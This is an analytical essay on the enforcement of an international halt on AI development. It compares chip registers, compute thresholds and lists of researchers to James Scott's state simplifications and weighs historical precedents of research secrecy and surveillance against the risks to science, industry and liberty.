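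These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how many cheats it would catch. Ranking the tools by their usefulness to an AI monopoly would nearly reverse the order. The database could start soon but would miss well-hidden projects. The inventory would help most with finding them, but it requires an authority that doesn't exist.

Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's strength to comparing what a country reports with what inspectors measure and what other sources reveal. Such a comparison exposed North Korea's false plutonium declaration. An AI inspectorate could compare chip registers, power readings and interviews in the same way, but counting chips would reveal less than counting nuclear material. Diverted uranium is missing from the next count, whereas a chip used to train a banned model is still in its rack with the correct serial number. Inspectors would also have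 to check what the chips compute, and those checks are the least developed part of the system.

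## How does this visibility compare with Scott's state simplifications?

An AI monopoly would know most AI projects only through records such as chip registers, computation figures and lists of researchers. Scott described states that came to know their subjects in much the same way. As in his account, the records would omit a great deal, and people would change their behaviour to suit them. The comparison is only partial, because Scott's officials did most harm by remaking what they measured, while the monopoly's worst failure would probably be overlooking a rival missing from its records.

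### Five features of a state simplification

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott uses "state simplifications" to mean the maps, censuses and registers through which officials view a society they can't observe directly. He says in the first two chapters that these records have at least five features. The table uses those features to compare a land register with the chip register in MIRI's draft treaty.

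| Feature | Land register | Chip register |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only what interests officials | Who owes tax on each field | Which chips could help train a banned model |
| Documentary | Numbered plots linked to written titles | Serial numbers and locations in a file |
| Static | Boundaries on the day of the survey | Holdings at the last update, up to 90 days ago |
| Aggregate | Taxable land in a province | Computing capacity in a country |
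| Standardised | Every plot measured in the same units | Every chip converted to H100-equivalents |

Officials produce such facts by choosing a common unit, sorting each item into a class, and adding up the classes. Everything in a class then counts as identical, although the people who compile the figures know it isn't.

A measure can also change the thing it measures. In the 1790s, the French government began taxing houses by their number of doors and windows. An assessor could count these from outside, and the total was a fair guide to the house's size. Peasants responded by building and renovating their homes with as few openings as possible. The government could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate, but Scott writes that the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

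People adapt to software in the same way. The Belfer Center essay *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, which extends Scott's ideas to computing, mentions a New York restaurant named Thai Food Near Me, after a phrase customers type into map searches. Amazon drivers have hung smartphones in trees to trick the company's system.

### A FLOP threshold and a timber yield

A compute threshold reduces an AI model to the number of operations used to train it, much as the German foresters Scott describes reduced a forest to the timber it would yield. That number leaves out the quality of the data, the skill of the developers, the computation the model uses when it answers questions, and what anyone intends to do with the model.

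In Scott's forestry example, the crown wanted revenue from timber, so the foresters measured almost exactly what it cared about. An AI enforcer cares about danger, which nobody knows how to measure, so it counts computation instead. In that respect, a FLOP threshold is closer to Scott's door-and-window tax, which used the number of openings in a house as a stand-in for its size.

Researchers disagree about how well computation stands in for risk. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changing quickly. Some small recent models outperform much larger older ones. Developers can also improve a finished model with relatively little computation, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Hooker concluded that the thresholds governments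 had chosen would probably fail to reduce risk, and suggested that any threshold should be adjusted as the field changes and form part of a wider index.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. They also called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and said regulators should use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what to do about them.

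European and American laws mostly follow this advice. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can add smaller models on other grounds, such as the number of users. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An American executive order temporarily required reports on models above 10^26 operations, but it set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because its drafters saw that one number didn't fit every kind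 of model.

Crossing a threshold in these laws brings paperwork and tests, whereas MIRI's draft makes almost any training run above 10^24 FLOP illegal. Heim and Koessler's defence doesn't cover such a ban, because the number alone decides the outcome. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that a ban needs a limit somewhere, and that setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They leave the wider debate about whether FLOP is the right measure to other papers. For somewhat smaller runs, their draft doesn't rely on the number alone, and allows only approved techniques.

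A compute threshold also goes out of date, as Scott says static facts do. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If training methods have become three times as efficient each year since then, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from that time with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026, and the presumption of risk wouldn't apply.

Unlike the trees that foresters measured, people would also adapt to the threshold. When officials in Florence surveyed the city's subjects in 1427, an improbable number gave their age as just under 18, when liability for taxes and conscription began, or just over 60, when the head tax ended. Under a halt, inspectors should expect a similar cluster of training runs declared at slightly less than 10^22 FLOP. The threshold would also reward anyone who found a way to do more with less computation.

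### A chip register and a land register

Before land registers, villages often had rules about land that outsiders couldn't understand. In parts of Russia, a household might farm ten to fifteen scattered strips to get some of every kind of soil, and the village reshuffled the strips as families grew or shrank. On large Norwegian farms, a household owned a share of the farm's value rather than particular fields. These arrangements worked for the people who lived with them, but a tax official needed a named owner for every plot.

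Surveyors made cadastral maps, which show the boundaries of each plot and are linked to a register of owners. The maps don't show what the soil is like or how hard the land is to work. Tax assessors later added some of this information, but they ignored the straw, rabbits, frogs and mushrooms that people also took from a wheat field.

The register had the force of law, so it changed who owned what. In India, British rule turned the people who paid the land tax into full owners, and millions of cultivators and labourers lost customary rights. In Russia, reforms begun in 1906 divided the village of Novoselok into 17 separate farmsteads. Elsewhere, some peasants registered a consolidated farm and went on working their old strips. Scott thinks the best evidence that the state still knew too little about the Russian countryside came during the First World War, when it couldn't tell how much grain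 it could reasonably take. Its demands ruined some farmers, while others hoarded grain.

Chips need much less translation because they already have serial numbers and usually legal owners. A chip register would mostly record existing property rights. The register in MIRI's draft would show which chips are where, but not what they compute, for whom, or with what result. An inspector with only the register would be like a tax official who knew the area of a field but not what grew there.

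Registering chips would still change the rights that come with owning them. Anyone with more than 16 H100s would keep legal title but could no longer keep the chips where they liked or use them unobserved. Groups that share machines informally, such as university departments using one cluster, would have to name someone responsible for the machines.

Manufacturers would also design chips to fit the rules, as they have already done under American export controls. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800 for Chinese customers, which computed about as fast as an H100 but had links less than half as fast. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A year later, American officials stopped using link speed as a criterion, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new rules. MIRI's amendment of April 2026 closed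 a similar gap by adding memory to the definition of a covered cluster, before any treaty existed.

Even an honestly kept land register can be badly wrong. Thomas Jefferson, arguing for a regular grid of plots in the American West, cited Massachusetts, where people held between 10 and 100 per cent more land than their deeds granted. Scott warns against assuming that facts on the ground match facts on paper. Land stays in place, so an official who doubts the record can measure it again, but if a government leaves chips off the register, inspectors have to find them first.

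### Lists of researchers and surnames

Officials who wanted to tax or conscript people had to tell them apart. In medieval England, about 90 per cent of men had one of six first names, so clerks added a second name, inventing one if necessary. Many people in the rolls probably never knew what name the clerk had given them. Surnames became permanent only as people needed them, for example to claim a father's land.

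The Florentine survey of 1427 shows how such a list becomes less detailed with distance from the city. About a third of households in Florence gave a second name, compared with a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Local elites didn't cooperate, many ordinary people resisted, and the city went back to its old tax system.

In 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, ordered Filipinos to take surnames from a catalogue. Each town received a few alphabetical pages, and in some towns nearly all surnames still begin with the same letter. Officials could not accept documents bearing any other name, and teachers had to use the new names in class. But the registers rarely recorded people's previous names, so officials struggled to trace property and tax payments from earlier years.

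AI researchers already have surnames, passports and usually long publication records, so an enforcer's difficulty would be deciding who belongs on the list. The list would record a person's employer, job title and publications, but not what the person knows or is thinking about, and it would treat everyone in the same category alike. Scott makes this point about employment statistics, which reduce complicated working lives to a few categories. Someone who tunes a company's spam filter and someone with an untested idea for replacing the Transformer might both appear as "machine learning engineer".

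Like the Florentine survey, the list would be most complete near the centre. Companies have so far chosen to publish the names of many people who work on their leading models. If being named led to interviews and monitoring, companies would have a reason to publish fewer names, and researchers might describe their work differently or pretend to leave the field. The list would be least complete for people outside the industry who are trying something unfamiliar, whom an inspector would also be least likely to find by other means.

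Clavería's methods suggest that people accept an official label once they can't get anything without it. An enforcer could make registration a condition for using large data centres or for receiving the payments MIRI's draft proposes for researchers who switch to other work. This would bring in people who need chips or money, but a researcher whose project needs neither would lose nothing by staying off the list.

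### Moving chips and moving villagers

When Tanganyika, the mainland part of today's Tanzania, became independent in 1961, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived in scattered homesteads. Its first leader, Julius Nyerere, wanted them to live in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water and farmers could share tractors. For years he insisted that nobody should be forced to move, but in December 1973, disappointed with the results, he made village living compulsory.

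Officials chose sites quickly, often beside main roads where they could easily reach and supervise people. They threatened to withhold famine relief from anyone who refused to move. Police and militia pulled down or burned houses, partly to stop people from returning. About 60 per cent of the new villages were on semi-arid land that couldn't support permanent farming, and many people had to walk far to usable fields. Harvests suffered so badly that Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food between 1973 and 1975.

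The village plans covered houses, roads and sections of communal field. They left out what the farmers knew about water, soil and when to move on, because officials assumed experts knew better. Scott compares the campaign with officials' replacement of the "unimproved" forest with something easier to read.

MIRI's draft would move chips for a similar reason: inspectors can't watch thousands of scattered sites. Tanzanian officials liked sites near roads, and the draft similarly calls for declared clusters to be within reach of an international airport. The Tanzanian campaign largely spared wealthy, densely settled regions whose crops earned foreign currency and which had many people in government. The draft would likewise disturb the biggest companies least, since small owners would move their chips while the largest data centres, which are easier to watch, could stay put.

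Relocating chips would do much less harm than the schemes Scott describes, because nobody's food supply depends on where chips are kept. Chips work equally well in any building with enough power and cooling, and their owners could still use them remotely. Some users would lose more than convenience, including those who handle data that must not leave a hospital, control machines that can't wait for a distant reply, or do research on the hardware itself.

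Of these four measures, moving the chips would most change what is being measured. It would also help inspectors most, because any large cluster elsewhere would stand out. Straight rows helped the foresters in a similar way, by making a tree out of place easy to see.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Scott's officials had to simplify things that really were diverse, whereas chip manufacturers have already done most of the simplifying for AI inspectors. The foresters' *Normalbaum* was an average that no actual tree matched, but one H100 is nearly the same as another. Officials also had to send surveyors into every village, while AI inspectors could begin in the few factories that make advanced chips. Inspectors have more simplifying to do as more companies design their own chips, because they have to convert each type into H100-equivalents and decide whether to compare speed, memory or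 both.

An enforced halt also has a narrower aim than Scott's planners had. He argues that the worst disasters needed four things together: a society simplified enough to manage, high-modernist confidence in a plan to redesign it, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. A halt would need the simplified records and a good deal of force, but it would only ban people from making certain things, not dictate how they farm, build or live. Scher and colleagues say that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence.

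That defence is weaker for a monopolist that builds advanced AI itself, because a dominant state or a body like MAGIC might well have confident plans for how its systems should change the economy. The other two conditions could also develop during a halt. Scott notes that war, depression and revolution encourage governments to seize emergency powers, and a treaty to prevent human extinction would be an emergency measure from the start. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the current race creates more.

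The comparison also fits some of the enforcer's work better than the rest. Counting chips is more like auditing a warehouse than mapping a village, but deciding which research is dangerous is much closer to codifying customary land rights. In early nineteenth-century France, a legislator named Lalouette proposed, unsuccessfully, to collect and classify every local farming custom and turn them all into law. He would have had to choose which of countless practices to recognise, and the code would have frozen customs that people were constantly adjusting. An official listing every forbidden line of AI research would face the same problem, in a field that changes faster than farming did.

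The greatest difference is how much each authority can miss without failing. *Seeing Like a State* reports that in seventeenth-century France, people often didn't pay the main land tax at all, and no community paid more than a third of what it owed. The crown made up the difference by imposing forced loans, selling offices, and lodging soldiers in towns that fell behind. These measures ruined some places, but the monarchy lasted another century. If an AI enforcer found only a third of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, it would miss more than 13 million.

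Clavería's register didn't have to be complete. Its supporters expected it to cost about 20,000 pesos and bring in 100,000 to 200,000 a year, so it could pay for itself several times over even if many people escaped it. Surveyors in Sweden drew fields with straighter edges than they had, because the small irregularities barely affected the tax. In a search for rival AI projects, the small irregularities could be what the monopoly is looking for. A register that leaves out sets of 16 chips or fewer summarizes the world's computing capacity very well, but it may omit the one project that matters.

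### What would failure look like?

The German forests failed slowly, and foresters could see the failure in timber yield, the quantity they cared about, so they had time to try remedies. They put up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees and raised ant colonies. The results were mixed, but there were still forests to repair.

A missed rival might not show up in any of the enforcer's figures, and the first sign of it might be the finished model. Somebody could be a day from secretly finishing a dangerous model while the chip register balanced, every declared training run was within the limits, and every listed researcher had passed an interview. Better records of declared activity might make the enforcer more confident without making the rival easier to find.

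The enforcer could guard against this by testing its records on the ground, for example by hiding some chips itself and seeing whether inspectors find them. This would test inspectors only against hiding methods their colleagues can think of, but it would still be better than relying on the register's internal consistency, which measures only the quality of the paperwork.

Software could make the problem worse. An enforcer would probably use AI systems to screen chip movements, code and interviews, because people couldn't review it all. The Belfer Center essay warns that such systems make the world legible to a machine but not to the person officially in charge. An inspector who sees only an all-clear can't tell whether there was no violation or the software wasn't able to detect it.

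The kind of failure Scott describes could also cause an AI monopoly to miss a rival. He argues that official schemes depend on informal cooperation that they don't create. In a work-to-rule strike, workers follow every regulation exactly and production almost stops. In Tanzania, the forced moves left farmers sceptical and uncooperative, and local leaders were reluctant to fine neighbours who neglected the communal fields.

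An AI enforcer would depend most on cooperation where its instruments are weakest. It could use satellites without anyone's goodwill, but to find a dozen people with a few hidden chips, it would usually need a colleague, landlord or supplier to notice something odd and choose to report it. Researchers who thought the rules arbitrary might stay silent, or fill in every form correctly and volunteer nothing. Harsh enforcement could then discourage honest people from helping while leaving the most determined rivals in place.

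### The case for legibility

Scott calls state simplifications the ordinary tools of modern government, as necessary for welfare and freedom as they are useful to a despot. He denies that his book is an anarchist case against the state, and says the costs and benefits of most interventions must be weighed case by case. He also doesn't romanticise local customs. In the village he uses to illustrate customary land rights, women who have married into the community and have no children yet are not fed during a severe famine and must return to their home villages.

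AI has no equivalent of the old commons that land registers helped destroy in Scott's account. Much of what outsiders can't see about AI today is kept secret by some of the world's richest companies. A rule that made their largest training runs visible would take little from the kind of people Scott wanted to protect. This argument is less convincing for rules that also cover students, volunteers and small firms.

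Good records also let a state act with more care. Scott's example is the American public health agency in Atlanta, now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose network of sample hospitals let it identify Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS. A government that knows little about its people has to use cruder methods. Scott borrows the political scientist Charles Lindblom's phrase "all thumbs and no fingers" to describe the premodern tax state, and says it lodged soldiers in towns as a result.

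An enforcer that couldn't tell whether a data centre was running a chatbot or a forbidden training run would have to switch off the chips or keep inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues want security features built into chips because finer control would let more chips keep working on harmless tasks with fewer inspections. For a hospital that relies on those chips, a more detailed view could mean less interference, provided the enforcer used the detail only to separate permitted work from forbidden work.

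Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang develop this defence into a theory in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017), arguing that a state's strength depends partly on how much it knows about its citizens and what they do. According to *Legibility and State Capacity*, Knowt's study notes on the article, their main concern is free-riding. Everyone benefits from public goods such as roads and defence, but each person would prefer that others paid. If the state can see who has contributed, people can't shirk so easily, and those who would pay if others did have less reason to hold back. On this account, legibility protects cooperative people from opportunists as well as helping rulers extract money.

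An AI halt has the same structure. A country that believed superintelligence was dangerous would want everyone to stop, but might be tempted to continue in secret if the others complied. A chip register would reassure the countries that wanted to comply. This is a reason to make AI development more visible, but a halt couldn't survive as much free-riding as a tax system can.

Lee and Zhang measured legibility by the accuracy of people's ages in national censuses. Where records are poor, reported ages tend to cluster at round numbers, as they did in Florence in 1427. The method is clever because researchers can apply it to many countries, but it has produced only 345 data points for 1960 to 2015. It may also partly reflect education, since people in places with more schooling are more likely to know their exact age.

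In *No taxation without informational foundation*, vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer combine statistics from many countries with histories of Argentina and Chile, and find that states with accurate information about their people, territory and economy are better at raising money. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), however, examines the land register that France began under Napoleon and argues that in unstable political conditions the benefits of such a project may not reach beyond the local level. If that also holds for a chip register, it could help each government police its own territory without giving the treaty body a reliable picture of the world.

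Good records can also serve a later and worse ruler. In May 1941, during the German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office mapped where the city's Jews lived, with one dot for every ten people. It drew on the unusually complete Dutch population register and on compulsory registration. The map and the lists guided the round-ups, and the Nazis eventually deported about 65,000 people. Scott stresses that someone could have used the same information to feed them. Dutch officials built the register without knowing who would later use it, and officials who drew up a list of AI researchers couldn't be sure of that either.

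Legibility also tends to grow. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, observes that rulers who know little about a region often let local elites govern it, giving up revenue and control. Better information makes those elites easier to monitor, which makes it more attractive to replace them with the ruler's own agents. Direct rule then gives the ruler a reason to invest in censuses and tax offices, which would have brought little immediate benefit before.

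MIRI's draft treaty begins with something like indirect rule. Member governments would register the chips in their own territory, and its technical body would check the results. Each improvement in what that body could see would reduce its need for the national authorities and strengthen the case for sending its own inspectors and gathering more information.

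## What would the watching do to science, industry and liberty?

Most of the people an AI monopoly watched would be doing nothing wrong, so most of the burden would fall on lawful work. Governments have restricted research and watched researchers before, and scholars have measured some of the effects. None of these cases closely matches a worldwide halt on AI, but they suggest that people avoid a restricted subject more than the law requires, sometimes for years after the restriction ends.

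### Information that is secret from birth

The strictest American law on research covers nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secret all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, and using that material to generate power. Only the Atomic Energy Commission could release the data. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to classify it. On the government's reading, the law covers even a bomb design that a private citizen works out from library books. The Act sets fines and prison terms for unauthorised disclosure.

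The courts have not settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine The Progressive from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled. Morland believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. Bostrom cites the episode to explain why secrets get out, since someone who thinks a ban makes the government unaccountable may publish in order to challenge it.

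Scher and colleagues treat the Act as a precedent for restricting AI research, but admit that a ban is harder to apply when the know-how is already spread across private companies. In 1946 most Americans who knew how to build a bomb had worked for the government, whereas much of what a rival AI project needs is in published papers.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 works case by case. When someone applies for a patent that could affect national security, government agencies can have the Patent Office order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts a year, but the agencies can renew it. Between 2005 and 2015 the office issued 1,171 orders and received 5.8 million applications, or about one order for every 5,000 applications.

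### Eleven thousand secret patents

During the Second World War, the patent office used an earlier version of this law far more heavily, imposing secrecy orders on about one application in 25. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used these orders to measure how secrecy affects invention.

Officials from four wartime agencies reviewed the applications. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree before the office would lift it. Inventors couldn't appeal, and from 1941 disclosure could bring two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic materials. It lifted some early, and a general order on 30 November 1945 cancelled the rest, except those on inventions the agencies still wanted kept secret. Fewer than 800 remained in force at the end of that year.

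Gross matched 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the likely total, with records of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret after the war. Firms that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting out of the affected fields until at least 1960, and some stopped patenting for a time. The effect was stronger for firms that had done no research for the war effort, and weaker for large firms. Later inventors were less likely to cite those of the firms' patents that had stayed secret for a long time. Gross attributes this to a generation of inventions that would have built on those patents but were never made.

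The policy seems to have kept the inventions secret. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war ended. This evidence covers only published writing, so it doesn't show whether foreign spies learned the secrets.

Patenting may have fallen more than invention did, because firms could keep inventing without applying for patents. In 1945 some officials running the programme worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work. The missing follow-on inventions are harder to explain this way.

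An AI monopoly would count fewer follow-on inventions in the forbidden field as a success. The harm would be to the surrounding work. Firms moved out of whole patent classes, which contain harmless inventions as well as secret ones. Similarly, a company that had to stop one project might avoid permitted work nearby, such as AI for medical diagnosis, because it couldn't be sure what would be forbidden next year. If small firms again reacted most, the largest companies would end up with a larger share of the permitted work.

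MIRI's draft treaty would go further than the wartime orders, which still let a firm use a secret invention internally or offer it to the government. The treaty would forbid the research itself, possibly for decades. But AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so losing the right to publish would probably hurt them less than it hurt manufacturers in the 1940s. The draft's procedure is also better, because researchers could ask the treaty body to clarify or move the boundary of the ban, and emergency restrictions would lapse unless the Executive Council approved them.

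### How America stopped controlling cryptography

Until 1996 the United States listed encryption as a munition, so anyone exporting encryption software needed the same kind of licence as an arms dealer. Scher and colleagues cite these rules as a precedent, but their history also gives reason for caution.

University researchers published powerful new methods of encryption in the 1970s. In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back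 into computers.

The rules also hurt American companies, which had to sell foreigners weakened products. Some used keys so short that a student in France broke one in about eight days in 1995. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and the government lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000.

Like encryption, a better way of training AI is a small piece of know-how that people can copy and businesses want, so a ban on such methods would probably leak in the same way. The encryption controls are weaker evidence about controls on chips, which can't be sent by email. American companies also pushed for the retreat on encryption, complaining that foreign competitors could sell strong encryption when they couldn't. A worldwide treaty would remove that source of pressure.

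### Scientists under suspicion

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities about scientists who might have hidden links to foreign institutions, mostly in China. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecuted several academics.

*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the NIH investigations began, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The gap was clearer when the comparison accounted for the papers' influence. The pandemic disrupted contact with China during the last two years of the data, so the investigations may not explain the whole gap.

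A survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities also supports this. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. The most worried scientists may have been the most likely to answer.

This is the closest parallel to monitoring AI researchers, because investigators never approached most of the scientists whose work seems to have suffered. A monopoly run by one state would have similar reasons to suspect foreigners. A treaty under which American and Chinese officials interviewed each other's researchers might be more even-handed, but it would reach more people directly.

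Monitoring could also prolong the halt. MIRI's draft would monitor people who work near restricted research, including many who study how to control advanced AI. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until methods for controlling advanced AI work, so it would last longer if these researchers changed fields to avoid inspectors.

### Reading about terrorism after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began reporting on documents that Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether the news changed what people read.

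Penney chose 48 English-language Wikipedia articles that matched terms the Department of Homeland Security used when monitoring social media for terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "nuclear enrichment". He compared their monthly views before and after June 2013, using data from January 2012 to August 2014 covering more than 81 million views. He also had 415 people recruited online rate the topics for privacy. Views fell by nearly 30 per cent, and by more for topics that people considered especially private, according to *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the Canadian research group where Penney was a fellow.

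Other events can distort a before-and-after comparison. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to articles on terrorism, and the later decline in their interest would look like a chilling effect. The larger fall for private topics fits fear of surveillance better than fading interest. The data count page views, not people, so they can't show how many readers stayed away.

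Reading these articles was legal, so if the news caused the fall, people changed their behaviour merely because someone might be watching. AI researchers under a halt would know that someone was watching, but their work requires them to read about AI, so they couldn't stop as easily as a casual reader. The finding probably applies best to students and hobbyists deciding whether to take up the subject.

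### What would industry lose?

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They hope the damage outside AI would be negligible, and note that AI chips are easy to tell apart from smartphone chips.

That seems optimistic. The draft restricts advances in manufacturing AI chips, and some of the same processes make chips for phones. Inspectors would struggle to block advances for AI chips without slowing them for phone chips. The draft would also halt AI chip production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor, and let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year.

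The burden would fall hardest on companies that obey. One critic of Bostrom's draft paper cites a cheaper way to enrich uranium with lasers. An international ban would stop firms that wanted fuel for power stations, but a government that wanted a bomb would ignore it. The draft proposes monitoring for violations and punishing them, but firms that obey would still lose the technology first.

### Could a system that finds rivals find dissidents?

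To find small projects, a monopoly would use many of the methods of a secret police force, including informants, interviews, financial records and software that scans what people write. Officials could use the same methods to find ten people organising a protest.

Bostrom, who imagined the High-tech Panopticon, lists several dangers himself. Better social control could protect despotic governments from rebellion. A dominant ideology or the views of an intolerant majority could be imposed on every part of life, and people with unusual beliefs could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous. People who thought everything they did was recorded might become more guarded and conventional.

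He adds that global governance has separate drawbacks. It could reduce useful competition and diversity among states, and people might consider it less legitimate than their own governments. Its bureaucracy could become rigid or stop serving the public. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end, because the rulers might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better way.

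The economist Bryan Caplan had made a similar argument earlier, in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He argued that twentieth-century totalitarian regimes weakened partly because new leaders abandoned their predecessors' policies, and partly because people could compare their lives with those in freer, richer countries. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with. Caplan put the chance at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, but admitted that this estimate involved a lot of guesswork.

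An enforcer with authority over every country would also lose defectors as a source of information. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet germ programme because Vladimir Pasechnik could defect to Britain. MIRI's draft treaty would offer informants asylum, but asylum works only if some country will refuse to send them back. A witness to wrongdoing by the treaty body, or by both of the governments that lead it, might have no such country to go to.

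Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a new danger might leave only hours or days to react. He concedes that such a system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if its builders never intend to activate it. But he argues that building a system carefully in calm times might reduce the overall danger, because it would keep a frightened government from building a worse system in a crisis.

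Critics reply that a government with these powers would put its own survival first, because it could protect the world only by staying in power. It would therefore suppress opponents and discourage even harmless inventions that created new centres of wealth. It would also have reason to develop dangerous technology for its own use, starting with the AI that ran the surveillance. Another criticism is that even governments that were not tyrannical would press to use a system built to prevent mass destruction against ordinary terrorism, and then against other crimes. Bostrom himself lists savings on ordinary policing among its benefits.

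Some who find these criticisms one-sided point out that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only during a limited period of danger. MIRI also intends its halt to end. But if the halt lasted decades, a generation of officials could have worked under no other system.

### MIRI's answer

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their agreement, namely the centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the current race is far more likely than their agreement to end in authoritarian rule.

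The argument starts from the possibility that somebody builds a superintelligence that does what its owner wants, which might give the owner unrivalled economic, military or technological power. As things stand, a private company would probably build it, perhaps in partnership with government agencies and with minimal public oversight, so one to ten people might control it. There would be few mechanisms to stop them from making their power permanent. A halt would prevent this and give the world time to build institutions that could govern the technology.

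Scher and colleagues add that governments already use similar powers. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications. Scher and colleagues would use multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency to limit any new powers the treaty gave a government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes automated checks that would protect privacy by default and involve a person only when needed.

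### Would the safeguards hold?

Whether a halt is better than the current race depends on what would happen without one. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, whoever owns it. On that view, preventing extinction justifies the halt, and the argument about concentrated power matters mainly to readers who think superintelligence can be controlled. For those who also think it is many decades away, a halt would mean accepting the harms of surveillance now to avoid a distant and uncertain danger.

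The argument also supports only a halt, not a monopoly. A dominant state, or a body like MAGIC, would have both the surveillance and the most advanced AI, so the small group that Scher and colleagues fear could be the one running the monopoly. Bostrom allows that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower imposing order on the rest of the world would in theory be satisfactory, but he doesn't claim that it would be desirable overall.

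The American precedents show that governments can do these things, but not that they can do so without harm. NSA surveillance, one of those precedents, seems to have discouraged people from reading Wikipedia.

Narrow authority can widen. When the wartime secrecy law began in 1940, its only penalty was the loss of patent rights. Congress added prison a year later, extended the law for the duration of the war in 1942, and replaced it with a permanent one in 1951. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy from military to economic security. But the permanent law also let inventors appeal and made agencies review each order every year, and the share of applications under secrecy fell about two-hundredfold. Legal limits can therefore work when the emergency fades. In an AI halt the emergency might not fade, because a dangerous project would probably need fewer and fewer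 chips.

MIRI's draft treaty would let the treaty body change the definition of restricted research, and Scher and colleagues expect that the ban might eventually cover approaches beyond machine learning. They also suggest that members might explore treating the deliberate development of superintelligence, at the expense of everyone else, as a crime against humanity.

Shared control would protect the two leading powers from each other, since either could veto a decision. It would protect a Chinese dissident or an American critic of the government much less, because each member would run its own agency to track researchers and punish violations. Bostrom's version of shared control, "structured transparency", would require several independent parties to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. He thinks this might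 be technically possible but leaves open how likely it is in practice.

Transparency may also conflict with confidentiality. To protect private information, Scher and colleagues suggest adopting the intelligence agencies' rule against passing on shared information without the supplier's consent. They note that the rule can keep information even from oversight bodies.

In 2026 Scher acknowledged that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use his methods for political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could apply them badly and harm research that was never restricted. He thinks some methods, such as whistleblowing, pose little risk, but others would need extremely careful implementation. The table compares what several of the proposed measures could reveal to a government looking for opponents.

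| Measure | Use against rival projects | Use against dissidents |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at factories | Limits the supply of unregistered chips | Almost none |
| Registering large sets of chips | Makes undeclared sets illegal | Identifies organisations with large computers |
| Power sensors in data centres | Help detect undeclared training | Almost none |
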